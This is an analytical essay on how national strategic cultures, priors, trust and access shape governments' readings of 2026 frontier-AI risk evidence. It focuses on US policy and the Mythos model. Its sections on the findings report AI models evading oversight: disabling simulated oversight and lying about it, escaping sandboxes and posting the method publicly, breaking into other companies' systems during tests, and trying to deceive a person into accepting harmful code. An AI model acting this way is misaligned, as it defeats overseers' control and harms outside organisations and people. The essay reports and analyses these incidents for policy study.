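# National strategic cultures and how states read the same AI risk evidence

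## What strategic culture is and how it could change a risk estimate

Governments that receive the same findings about artificial intelligence (AI) often disagree about what the danger is, who causes it and what policy should follow. One possible reason is strategic culture, the lasting beliefs and habits about threats, security and the state's role that shape how a country's officials judge dangers and respond to them. Cold War scholars developed the idea to explain Soviet thinking about nuclear weapons, and analysts have since applied it to the United States, China, India and many other countries.

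In September 2026, American and Chinese officials responded to the same warnings about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, by naming different dangers. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote that the industry should slow down so safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. President Donald Trump replied the next day. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he worried about giving up America's edge over China, since "whoever wins AI wins", and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were talking about "things that won't happen". He accepted that AI needs some regulation, and according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026), he insisted he was not downplaying the risk.

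In Beijing, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned instead on 14 September that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would get in the way of global rules for AI, Xinhua reported in *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). A day later he added that measures against loss of control must keep up with the technology, and that a few countries or companies could not solve the problem alone, according to the Chinese news portal 新浪网 in *事关AI风险，中方再回应：注意到美国业界人士的言论* (2026). That same weekend Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six risks of AI, which the Chinese finance site 金融界 summarised in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). He listed political security first, saying that hostile forces could use AI to mass-produce rumours and stir up opposition. The fourth risk he listed was that foreign countries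 hold back technology in the name of their own national security. Chen probably wrote the essay before Amodei's appeared, so it is better evidence of his ministry's standing worries than of its reaction to Amodei's essay.

Some of this contrast comes from what reporters asked. The question that drew Guo's first answer included Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the United States, so Guo was answering an accusation as well as a safety warning. Neither government took up the call to slow down, and *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) described the Chinese response as a dismissal. Even so, the same warnings led one president to talk about losing a race and a foreign ministry to talk about the harm that racing does.

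### The puzzle of Soviet nuclear doctrine

The political scientist Jack Snyder (1977) named the idea in *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, written for RAND, an American research institute. He was addressing a weakness in American nuclear policy. Planners had worked out "limited nuclear options", ways of fighting a small-scale nuclear war if deterrence failed. *Strategic Culture* (Echevarria, 2013) explains that these plans assumed both sides would choose targets and weapons to limit the damage. The assumption drew on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its users tended to picture each side as a "generic strategist" with no culture or preconceptions. A generic strategist in Moscow would agree with his counterpart in Washington that restraint on both sides was better than all-out war.

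Snyder doubted that real Soviet planners would see it. American and Soviet ideas about strategy had developed in different organisations, from different histories and under different technical limits, and he thought Soviet leaders might prefer to limit the damage through their own efforts rather than through tacit cooperation with the enemy. Suppose an American president orders a strike on a few isolated targets to signal restraint. A Soviet officer who has learned that a country protects itself by destroying the enemy's missiles before they are launched will see that strike as a reason to fire at the missiles at once. He is as rational as the American and has the same radar picture, but he interprets it differently.

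Snyder thought such differences lasted long enough to be called culture rather than "mere policy". He defined strategic culture as the full set of ideas, "conditioned emotional responses" and habits that a country's strategic community shares about nuclear strategy, and that its members pick up by instruction or imitation. *Strategic Culture*, a review that Kuznar, Heath and Popp (2023) prepared for the US Joint Staff, quotes this definition.

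Snyder stressed that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous and that even deep beliefs may change slowly as technology and circumstances change. In a crisis, immediate temptations and constraints might also influence Soviet leaders, whatever their doctrine. Twelve years later, Warner (1989) reviewed the Soviet record from 1954 onwards in *Soviet Concepts and Capabilities for Limited Nuclear War*. Soviet writers had shown some interest in limiting nuclear use, but they rejected the idea that anyone could fight a highly limited nuclear war, and Soviet operational doctrine still leaned strongly towards pre-emption. These findings are fairly close to what Snyder expected, but they concern doctrine, which was never tested in a nuclear war.

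Later scholars widened the idea well beyond nuclear strategy and had to decide what to leave out. Culture cannot explain a government's actions if it is defined to include all of them. Kuznar and colleagues, who compared 22 published definitions, therefore counted only traditional, repeated behaviour as culture and treated individual decisions as things to explain. They consider it an open question whether strategic culture influences what states do, and scholars still dispute whether anyone can test it.

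The concept may also not fit beliefs that change quickly. Colin Gray, one of the first writers on the subject, argued in *Strategic culture as context* (1999) that culture changes slowly, and that "culture" is probably too grand a word for a belief that people can reshape within a year or even a decade. An AI policy that began with one president and may end when he leaves office is therefore a poor candidate. Frontier AI is also too new for any country to have an old habit of thinking about it, so if culture is at work, officials must be applying older habits, for example about foreign technology or subversion. And Snyder's planners had to predict how other people would behave, whereas much of the evidence on AI concerns how machines behave, so an idea that worked for their problem may not work for AI.

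### Likelihood, importance and action

It is often unclear what people mean when they say a government "takes AI risk seriously". Its officials may think a harm is likely, they may think it is unlikely but would be terrible, or they may have passed a law, for whatever reason. A risk estimate is only the judgment of likelihood, and it is easy to infer the wrong one from what a government does.

A little arithmetic makes the point. Suppose that a government weighs its choices consistently. It will take a precaution when

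p × r × H > C

where p is the probability of the harm, r is the share of the risk that the precaution removes, H is how much the government minds the harm, and C is the cost of the precaution, including any lead over rivals that it would lose. Take a precaution that halves the risk (r = 0.5) and costs 10 units, and a harm that weighs 100 units. A government that puts the probability at 36% expects to save 18 units, so it acts. A government that puts it at 5% expects to save 2.5 and does nothing. But if this second government minds the harm five times as much, it expects to save 12.5 and acts too, with its estimate still at 5%. And if the precaution costs the first government 20 units instead of 10, because it has a lead to lose, it will do nothing while believing that the danger is seven times as likely as the other government thinks.

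So neither action nor inaction reveals a state's estimate of the risk, and official statements are only a little better. Trump's phrase about things that won't happen is a claim about likelihood, but his phrase about winning concerns what matters most and what would be lost by slowing down. He could have said it while thinking a disaster quite probable. Chen's list of six dangers is harder to interpret. He may have put political security first because he thinks that harm the most likely, because he minds it most, or because a minister of state security would be expected to begin there. His article also called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, as China Daily reported in *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), but neither that call nor the order of the list shows how likely he thinks each danger is.

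### How evidence moves an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, helps to locate the places where culture could have an effect. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability someone assigns to a claim before seeing the new evidence, and the posterior is the probability they assign afterwards. Odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

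Suppose two officials are assessing the claim that people will lose control of an AI system within ten years and that a disaster will follow. A company then reports that one of its models deceived the people testing it. If such a report has a 50% chance of appearing when the claim is true and a 10% chance when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 5, and each official multiplies their prior odds by 5. The one who began at 1% has prior odds of 1 to 99, which become 5 to 99, or a probability of about 4.8%. The one who began at 10% has prior odds of 1 to 9, which become 5 to 9, or about 36%.

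Now suppose that both officials only half trust the company. They think it equally likely that the company reports honestly, as above, and that it has a 30% chance of putting out an alarming report whether or not the claim is true. The report then has a 40% chance of appearing if the claim is true (half of 50% plus half of 30%) and a 20% chance if it is false (half of 10% plus half of 30%). The ratio of these two chances drops from 5 to 2.

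| Prior | Posterior if the official trusts the source (ratio 5) | Posterior if the official half trusts it (ratio 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 4.8% | about 2% |
| 10% | about 36% | about 18% |

All four officials have read the same report and raised their estimates as Bayes' rule requires, but the highest estimate is still about eighteen times the lowest. The rule doesn't supply a prior, which has to come from somewhere else, such as experience with earlier technologies or a view of how machines learn. On a question with so little history, reasonable people will start with different priors, so a low posterior doesn't prove that an official has ignored the evidence.

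There are two plainer signs of that. One is a prior of zero. If Trump meant literally that these things won't happen, no report could change his mind, because zero multiplied by any ratio is zero. He probably did not mean it literally. The other sign is trusting a source more when its conclusion is welcome, such as judging the same laboratory reliable when it reports progress and hysterical when it reports a failure.

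Differences in priors should also shrink as evidence accumulates. After three independent reports, each with a ratio of 5, the official who began at 1% would be at 56% and the one who began at 10% would be at 93%. With ratios of 2, they would be at only about 7% and 47%. Distrust slows this further when every report comes from the same doubtful company, because the reports are then no longer independent. On the numbers above, three reports from one half-trusted company have a combined ratio of about 5.4, compared with 8 for three from separate half-trusted companies. So the estimates of two governments with different priors should converge over a few years of findings if both trust the same testers, but may not if they trust different ones.

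### Where culture could enter

Culture could affect the prior. In at least one historical case, analysts' background assumptions seem to have changed an official estimate. According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), American analysts of the early Cold War projected their own preferences onto Soviet leaders, and their mistaken assumptions inflated their forecasts of Soviet nuclear forces throughout the 1950s. More reliable assessments began to appear in the 1970s, after American analysts had changed their methods.

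Strategic culture could also affect trust in the source. The September warnings came from the heads of American companies, one of whom also argued that China must not get ahead. An official in Beijing has reason to discount warnings from a competitor, whatever China's strategic culture. Trump discounted the same warnings from inside the United States. To show that culture plays a role, researchers would have to find distrust that goes beyond what the source's interests justify, or that persists when the source is neutral.

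Culture could also influence which harms officials focus on. Bayes' rule applies to one claim at a time, and officials choose which claim to assess. Chen could give a high probability to hostile propaganda and Trump a high probability to a Chinese lead, and the two men might still agree on how likely each one is. An official can care more about propaganda than about loss of control without thinking loss of control any less likely. Culture could affect how willing officials are to act as well, for instance by making any concession to a rival feel like a defeat. These may be culture's largest effects on policy, but only the prior and the trust in the source change the estimate of a given harm.

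The larger question is whether national habits of this kind, rather than the evidence, determine governments' risk estimates and their willingness to contribute to safety. Governments can contribute by providing money, staff for testing, information or political backing, by accepting binding rules, or by exercising restraint. What a government would give up by acting affects all of these, so its contribution and its risk estimate may have quite different causes.

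Factors other than culture could also explain why states read the same evidence differently. A state's position in AI development may matter more, since a country that builds the leading models risks losing its lead, while one that buys them risks losing its supply. The government in office may also matter more than culture. On the weekend when Trump spoke of winning, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, called for action to slow AI down, though both men share a national culture. Access to the evidence is also unequal, so officials who have tested a model may reasonably judge it differently from those who have only read about it. Finally, the findings may be ambiguous enough that careful readers in the same country would disagree about them.

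## The 2026 findings and who was allowed to examine them

Most of what governments argued about in 2026 came from a scientific review published in February, a model that Anthropic announced in April, and a series of accidents that AI companies disclosed from July onwards. Anyone could read the main results, but far fewer could run the models. A government that has tried a system on its own networks may estimate its risks differently from one that has only read about it, regardless of their strategic cultures.

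### The scientific review

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a common text. It is the second edition of a review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led a writing team of more than 30 people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to companies, civil society groups, senior researchers and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

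China, the EU, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) all had nominees on that panel. The published list doesn't include the United States, but American researchers helped write the review. American companies commented on it, as did G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi. The nominees gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. China and Saudi Arabia, for example, each chose someone who could read the draft and object to it, but this does not commit either government to anything in the text.

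On cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-backed attackers were already using AI. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. One developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used AI to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, leaving only the critical decisions to people. Nobody had yet reported an attack that AI carried out alone from start to finish. It was uncertain whether AI had made attacks more frequent or more severe, partly because better detection also raises the number of recorded attacks. It was also uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from AI.

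There is strong evidence that AI models have knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but weak evidence about how much they help people make one. One model did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Few studies measure that help directly, since laws and treaties limit what researchers may try, and those that exist rely on harmless stand-in tasks. One recent study found that AI helped substantially more than the internet alone, while earlier studies, with small samples and weaker models, had found little or no effect. Officials can read the companies' statement that they could not rule out the danger as an admission that nobody found anything or as a warning, depending on whether they already think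 the danger is small or large.

The review defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities, but they listed early signs. In the laboratory, some models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Models were also getting better at recognising when they were being tested, so a good test result had become less reassuring. Experts disagreed widely about how likely a disaster was, and the evidence could not settle whether current behaviour would become dangerous. An official who initially put the probability at 1% and another who put it at 10% could both read this chapter of the review without changing their estimates much.

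### Mythos

The review covered evidence published before December 2025. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview (Mythos) and withheld it from general release. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* (2026), the company reported that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one that was 27 years old. Anthropic had not trained it for this work, and the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. Engineers with no security training could ask for an attack overnight and have a working one in the morning. In a safety exercise, researchers instructed an early version to break out of an isolated computer and contact one of them. It did, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

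More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched on the day of the announcement, so Anthropic could not describe them without helping attackers. It instead published cryptographic commitments, which will let others confirm later that it already had the details. Until the patches arrive, outsiders have to trust the company's count for most of the flaws.

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved 73% of its expert-level security exercises, none of which any model had solved before April 2025. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that it thought would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could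 plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network was also an easy target, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small and weakly defended systems, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos. It finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In November 2025 AISI had estimated that the cyber abilities of AI models doubled every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded even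 the faster trend, though nobody could tell yet whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026), published on 20 May, reported that security professionals were calmer about Mythos than governments were. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security company Semgrep, called the model a real technical advance but thought the reaction went beyond what anyone knew about its effects in the field. A researcher with early access said that AI had been finding more flaws than people could handle for months or even years, and that the hard part was checking and fixing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, pointed out that most attackers still manage without AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reported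 that Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, had shown that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery.

None of this contradicts AISI's findings. The institute measured what the model could do to an undefended network, while the professionals estimated how much extra harm would follow in a world where defenders also have AI and criminals are already skilled. Even the early-access researcher thought that Mythos needed less expert guidance than its predecessors, which lowers the barrier for beginners. A government could accept every measurement and still agree with either the professionals or the alarmed officials.

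### The testing incidents

The accidents began to come out in July, two months after the Reuters article. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had entered the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had been working on a security problem in an environment with limited internet access. They found a way onto the open internet and went to Hugging Face for help with the problem (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The week before OpenAI's disclosure, Hugging Face had described the intrusion as the work of an autonomous AI agent from end to end. Bengio and colleagues had written in February that nobody had reported such an attack in the real world, a statement that was out of date within six months.

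Similar incidents at Anthropic soon came to light. Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) recounted that three Anthropic models had reached the systems of three organisations during tests in which internet access had been left on by mistake, and that Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had entered another company's systems. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported a further OpenAI case that closely resembled Anthropic's. On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the exercise had directed Gemini to seek information held by a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one, and that the model stopped when it recognised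 that the companies were real.

An outside testing firm, Irregular, was running the tests in the Google case and in similar ones at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and it told Sabin that the same security issues lay behind them. Much of this evidence therefore concerns one faulty arrangement that several companies shared, so the cases at the four companies amount to fewer than four independent warnings. A model that attacks a real company after mistaking it for a fictional one also hasn't clearly defied anybody. The Hugging Face case is more worrying because the models worked to get around a limit that OpenAI had set.

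The AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own in July, during 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models (*Incident Report*, 2026). In 10 of the runs a model went outside the bounds of the test, and AISI counted 19 such actions, some of them directed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5, a later model than the Preview, took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to deceive a person into accepting harmful code, and the person refused.

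AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and in some runs an error in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve by permitted means. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, so they are not 19 separate pieces of evidence. AISI found no resulting harm and could not be sure when the model understood that its targets were real. But in some runs the model behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly and nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

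Several experts suspected the companies of advertising. Xinhua quoted Konstantinos Gkoutzis, of Imperial College London, who thought OpenAI's warning about its unreleased model's skills conveniently advertised the model. This suspicion is a fair reason to discount a company's account, but it applies much less to AISI, which sells no models and had to admit that its own monitoring was inadequate.

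Dario Amodei's September call for a slowdown is a proposal, and whether the findings are correct does not depend on it. A government can accept all the findings and still reject the proposal because of what it would lose by slowing down.

### Who could examine Mythos

Anthropic told American officials first, briefing the country's cybersecurity agency and the Commerce Department before the announcement. It also gave the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence, access to the model. The Next Web reported that by the end of April the White House was opposing a plan to extend access from about 50 organisations to 120. The White House feared misuse and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without degrading the federal government's service. The US government could therefore examine the model and had some influence over who else could.

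Britain was the only other country with access at that point, according to *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a New York Times article of 22 April carried by the Miami Herald. The European Commission had met Anthropic at least three times but still had no access, because they could not agree on how the company would share the model. Germany's cybersecurity agency had no access either, though its president had visited Anthropic's staff in San Francisco and gained what she called "meaningful insight". The visit gave her more information than the public had, but much less than AISI had.

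The EU's position improved a little before the summer. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that by 3 June Anthropic had offered the EU access and OpenAI had decided to open its own restricted cyber model to the Commission. Then on 12 June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an order that Fortune (2026) noted also covered foreigners inside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to comply. AISI was running Mythos 5 again by late July, so Washington must have lifted the ban or made an exception for at least one ally.

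China had the least access. A representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access, and the company refused on the spot, according to The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model* (2026). Chinese banks, energy companies and government agencies run much of the same software in which Mythos had found flaws. But when Anthropic briefly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, to the public in June, people in China got around the company's geographical restrictions and posted their impressions, as *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes. The safeguards meant they could judge the model's general ability but probably not the skills that had alarmed governments.

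India spent months negotiating for access to Mythos. On 13 July its IT secretary, S. Krishnan, said that talks with Anthropic and the US authorities were continuing and that American export restrictions were a hurdle. IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reported that CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, was meanwhile testing software with substitute models that offered an estimated 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities. The agency could not yet run Mythos itself, and such a percentage can mislead. In AISI's simulated attack, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 73% as many steps as Mythos on average but never finished. An official working with a 70% substitute might therefore never see a model complete the attack, which was the result that worried others. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026)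 reported on 4 November that CERT-In had gained access, and ministry sources said that it would begin slowly.

Little is publicly known about the Gulf states' access. Anthropic named no Saudi or Emirati body as a partner, and in early June Chatham House described everyone other than the American, British and EU recipients as excluded. Anthropic did not name about 40 of the organisations with access, so a Gulf body could be one of them, but there is no evidence that one is. The UAE had a partnership with OpenAI that offered chatbot access across the country, but that is no use for testing a restricted cyber model. Chatham House warned that siding with a superpower does not guarantee access to its best systems in a crisis.

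Governments without access to the model also lacked details of most of what it had found, because Anthropic had committed to publishing them only after patches were in place, as Digital Watch explained. These governments could read AISI's scores and test conditions, but could not tell from them which of their own systems were exposed.

### What access alone could do to an estimate

In a hypothetical case, two governments assess the claim that attackers with a model like Mythos could shut down the national payment system, which in each country runs on its own software. Both governments trust the published sources equally, dislike the harm equally, and start with a 10% probability that the claim is true. The published findings have a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises both estimates to about 18%. One government then runs the model against a copy of its payment system. We assume that such a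 test succeeds 80% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false.

If the test succeeds, the ratio is 8 and the estimate rises to 64%. If it fails, the ratio is 20% divided by 90%, or about 0.22, and the estimate falls to 5%. The government without access stays at 18% either way. The estimate of the government with access is therefore about three and a half times the other's if the test succeeds and about a quarter of it if the test fails, and culture plays no part in the difference.

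The government with access cannot know beforehand whether the test will raise or lower its estimate. It should expect the test to succeed about 23% of the time, and its two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average to its original 18%. So exclusion does not automatically make a government complacent. It may leave the government more frightened than a reassuring test would. Some of the calmest people in the Reuters article had used the model.

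Distrust can widen the gap. A government that checks three separate findings itself could go from 10% to 93%, like the official with three independent reports in the earlier example. A government that must take all three from a single half-trusted company would reach only 38%. AISI's published results should narrow this difference for governments that trust British testers, but Beijing may see AISI as an agency of an American ally.

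These invented numbers show that unequal access could explain even a large disagreement about cyberattacks, especially about the danger to one country's own systems. It explains much less of the disagreement about biological weapons or loss of control. India and the EU could not have learned from access to Mythos whether a novice can really make a biological weapon, or whether the behaviour AISI saw would grow more dangerous in stronger models, and nobody in Washington or London had settled those questions either.

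## The United States: keeping the lead over China

Since early 2025, President Trump's officials have argued that the greatest danger in AI is that America will lose its lead to China, and that rules that slow American companies make this more likely. They held this view well before Anthropic announced Mythos. The US government could examine the 2026 findings more closely than any other government could, so a lack of information does not explain its position.

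### The argument for staying ahead

In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, his AI adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits. On this view, if China had the largest ecosystem, an authoritarian government would have the best tools for surveillance, censorship and war. Because American rules do not bind Chinese laboratories, a rule that delays American companies by six months gives Chinese competitors that time, and they have not promised to use it for safety.

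Staying ahead also gives the United States early warning. The plan describes the risks in American frontier models as a likely "preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have, so testing those models gives the country some time to prepare. Trump went further in September 2026 and said that winning would itself help deal with the risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026).

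A careful official could accept this argument without being indifferent to disasters. Suppose a safety rule would halve a 5% chance of disaster but raise the chance that China takes the lead from 20% to 30%. The rule would lower the risk of disaster by 2.5 percentage points and raise the risk of losing the lead by 10, so it would be worth having only if the disaster were more than four times as bad as losing the lead. For an official who puts the chance of disaster at 36%, the same rule would lower that risk by 18 points and would be worth having even if the disaster were only 60% as bad as losing the lead. Whether to adopt the rule therefore depends on how likely the disaster is and how much the rule affects the race, and the administration has published no estimate of either in its main statements on AI.

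The argument is weakest on accidents at home. If an American company loses control of its own model, being ahead of China doesn't protect anyone. A lead does give the United States more time, and Dario Amodei wants to use some of it for safety. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that, in the same essay that called for a slowdown, he argued that the United States should hold back China's progress and keep restricting its purchases of advanced chips. He and Trump therefore agree that the lead is worth having, but disagree about whether the danger at home is large enough to justify giving up part of it.

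### From Paris to New Delhi

Vice President Vance (2025), in his *Remarks* to the AI Action Summit in Paris that February, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He said the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The harms he named were censorship, ideological bias in AI systems, and authoritarian regimes that steal American technology and use AI for surveillance and propaganda. He mentioned the fear of mass job losses only to reject it. None of his four main points dealt with biological weapons or loss of control. The threats in the speech came from governments, both rivals that would steal the technology and allies that would kill it with regulation.

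Vance also said that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, politicians should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the company. This is a fair question, since large firms can afford compliance costs that would put small ones out of business, but it gives no reason to discount AISI's findings.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and would look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. The statement does not mention loss of control. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He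 also tasked the centre with protecting American technology from burdensome foreign rules.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. A statement published by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* said the centre continued the old institute's core mission under a new name. The testing record supports that statement, at least for the harms Lutnick listed. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

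Still, the word "demonstrable" matters more than the new name. Testers can demonstrate a danger that already shows up in today's models, but not one that would appear only in stronger models, however likely it is. Cyberattacks met this standard in the evidence that Bengio and colleagues reviewed in February 2026, but loss of control did not. But the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that summer that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

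The Action Plan followed in July 2025. Its title page reads "Winning the Race", but it also covers safety. It names cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as possible near-term risks of frontier models, and it assigns CAISI to test for them. It would require research institutions with federal funding to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and it calls for enforcing this rather than relying on voluntary promises. It also calls on agencies to prepare for AI failures that disrupt critical services.

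The plan's passage on how models work is a good example of a reading, or what a government takes a finding to mean. It acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain a particular output. Someone worried about loss of control might conclude that companies should wait before building anything stronger. The White House concluded that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence, and proposed a research programme on understanding and controlling them so that the armed forces could use them more fully. Both conclusions might lead to much the same research, but only the first is a reason to slow development.

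The plan instructs the government's standards institute to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. The main threats it identifies are foreign adversaries and "red tape", including state rules. States could lose some federal AI money if their rules are too burdensome. Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable" in a White House (2025) announcement of the plan.

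In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, delivered in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios (2026) said that "we totally reject global governance of AI". He thought that a focus on "speculative risks" would protect dominant companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He wanted laws to protect children, intellectual property and workers and to prevent censorship, and he announced an initiative on secure standards for AI agents. But he didn't mention AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons, though a plan he had signed seven months earlier covered both. He had come to New Delhi to promote American AI exports, so the omission probably had more to do with his audience than with his estimate of the risks.

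Kratsios warned that the world could abandon AI out of fear, as he said it had abandoned nuclear power, which he described as a source of abundance. Caution can mean losing benefits, but part of the fear of nuclear power came from real accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Kratsios also named lack of public trust as one of the two main obstacles to AI adoption in America, and an early AI disaster would probably reduce that trust further. His example therefore also supports preventing accidents while the industry is young.

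### Guarding Mythos

The administration took Mythos seriously from the start. On 17 April 2026 Amodei met officials at the White House, which wanted wider government access to the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). But the White House opposed giving about 70 more companies access, as The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported. Officials had security concerns, and Sacks and others also believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

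So these officials accepted the finding that Mythos could discover and exploit software flaws. They wanted the government to have more of that ability and tighter limits on who else had it. Those limits reduced safety, because operators of critical infrastructure were among the organisations already using the model, and some of the 70 would presumably have used it to repair their own systems.

Two weeks after the June order against foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, some American companies regained access to Mythos, according to Albergotti and Smith (2026) in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, although an executive order in June had disclaimed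 any licensing system. These controls differ sharply from the position Vance took in Paris, which the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* describes as a case for "permissionless innovation". The difference suggests that the administration objected to controls because they weaken America against its rivals, not on principle. It might therefore have accepted these particular controls if it thought they kept a valuable weapon out of foreign hands.

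The White House's resistance to wider Mythos access may have more ordinary explanations. Any government might restrict a powerful hacking tool for fear of misuse. The administration and Anthropic had also only just begun to repair relations after the company refused the military unconditional use of its software (The Star, *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*, 2026), so some of the resistance may have been left over from that quarrel. The policy was also not very well organised. In June, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, found that technology chiefs at federal agencies had no clear direction on how to obtain or use the model. If the White House had had a settled plan to turn Mythos into a national advantage, it would probably have told its own agencies what to do with it.

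The June order sorted users by nationality, even inside the United States, which is harder to explain by concern about misuse alone. A policy aimed only at misuse would sort users by how trustworthy and secure they are.

### Trump's answer to the call for a slowdown

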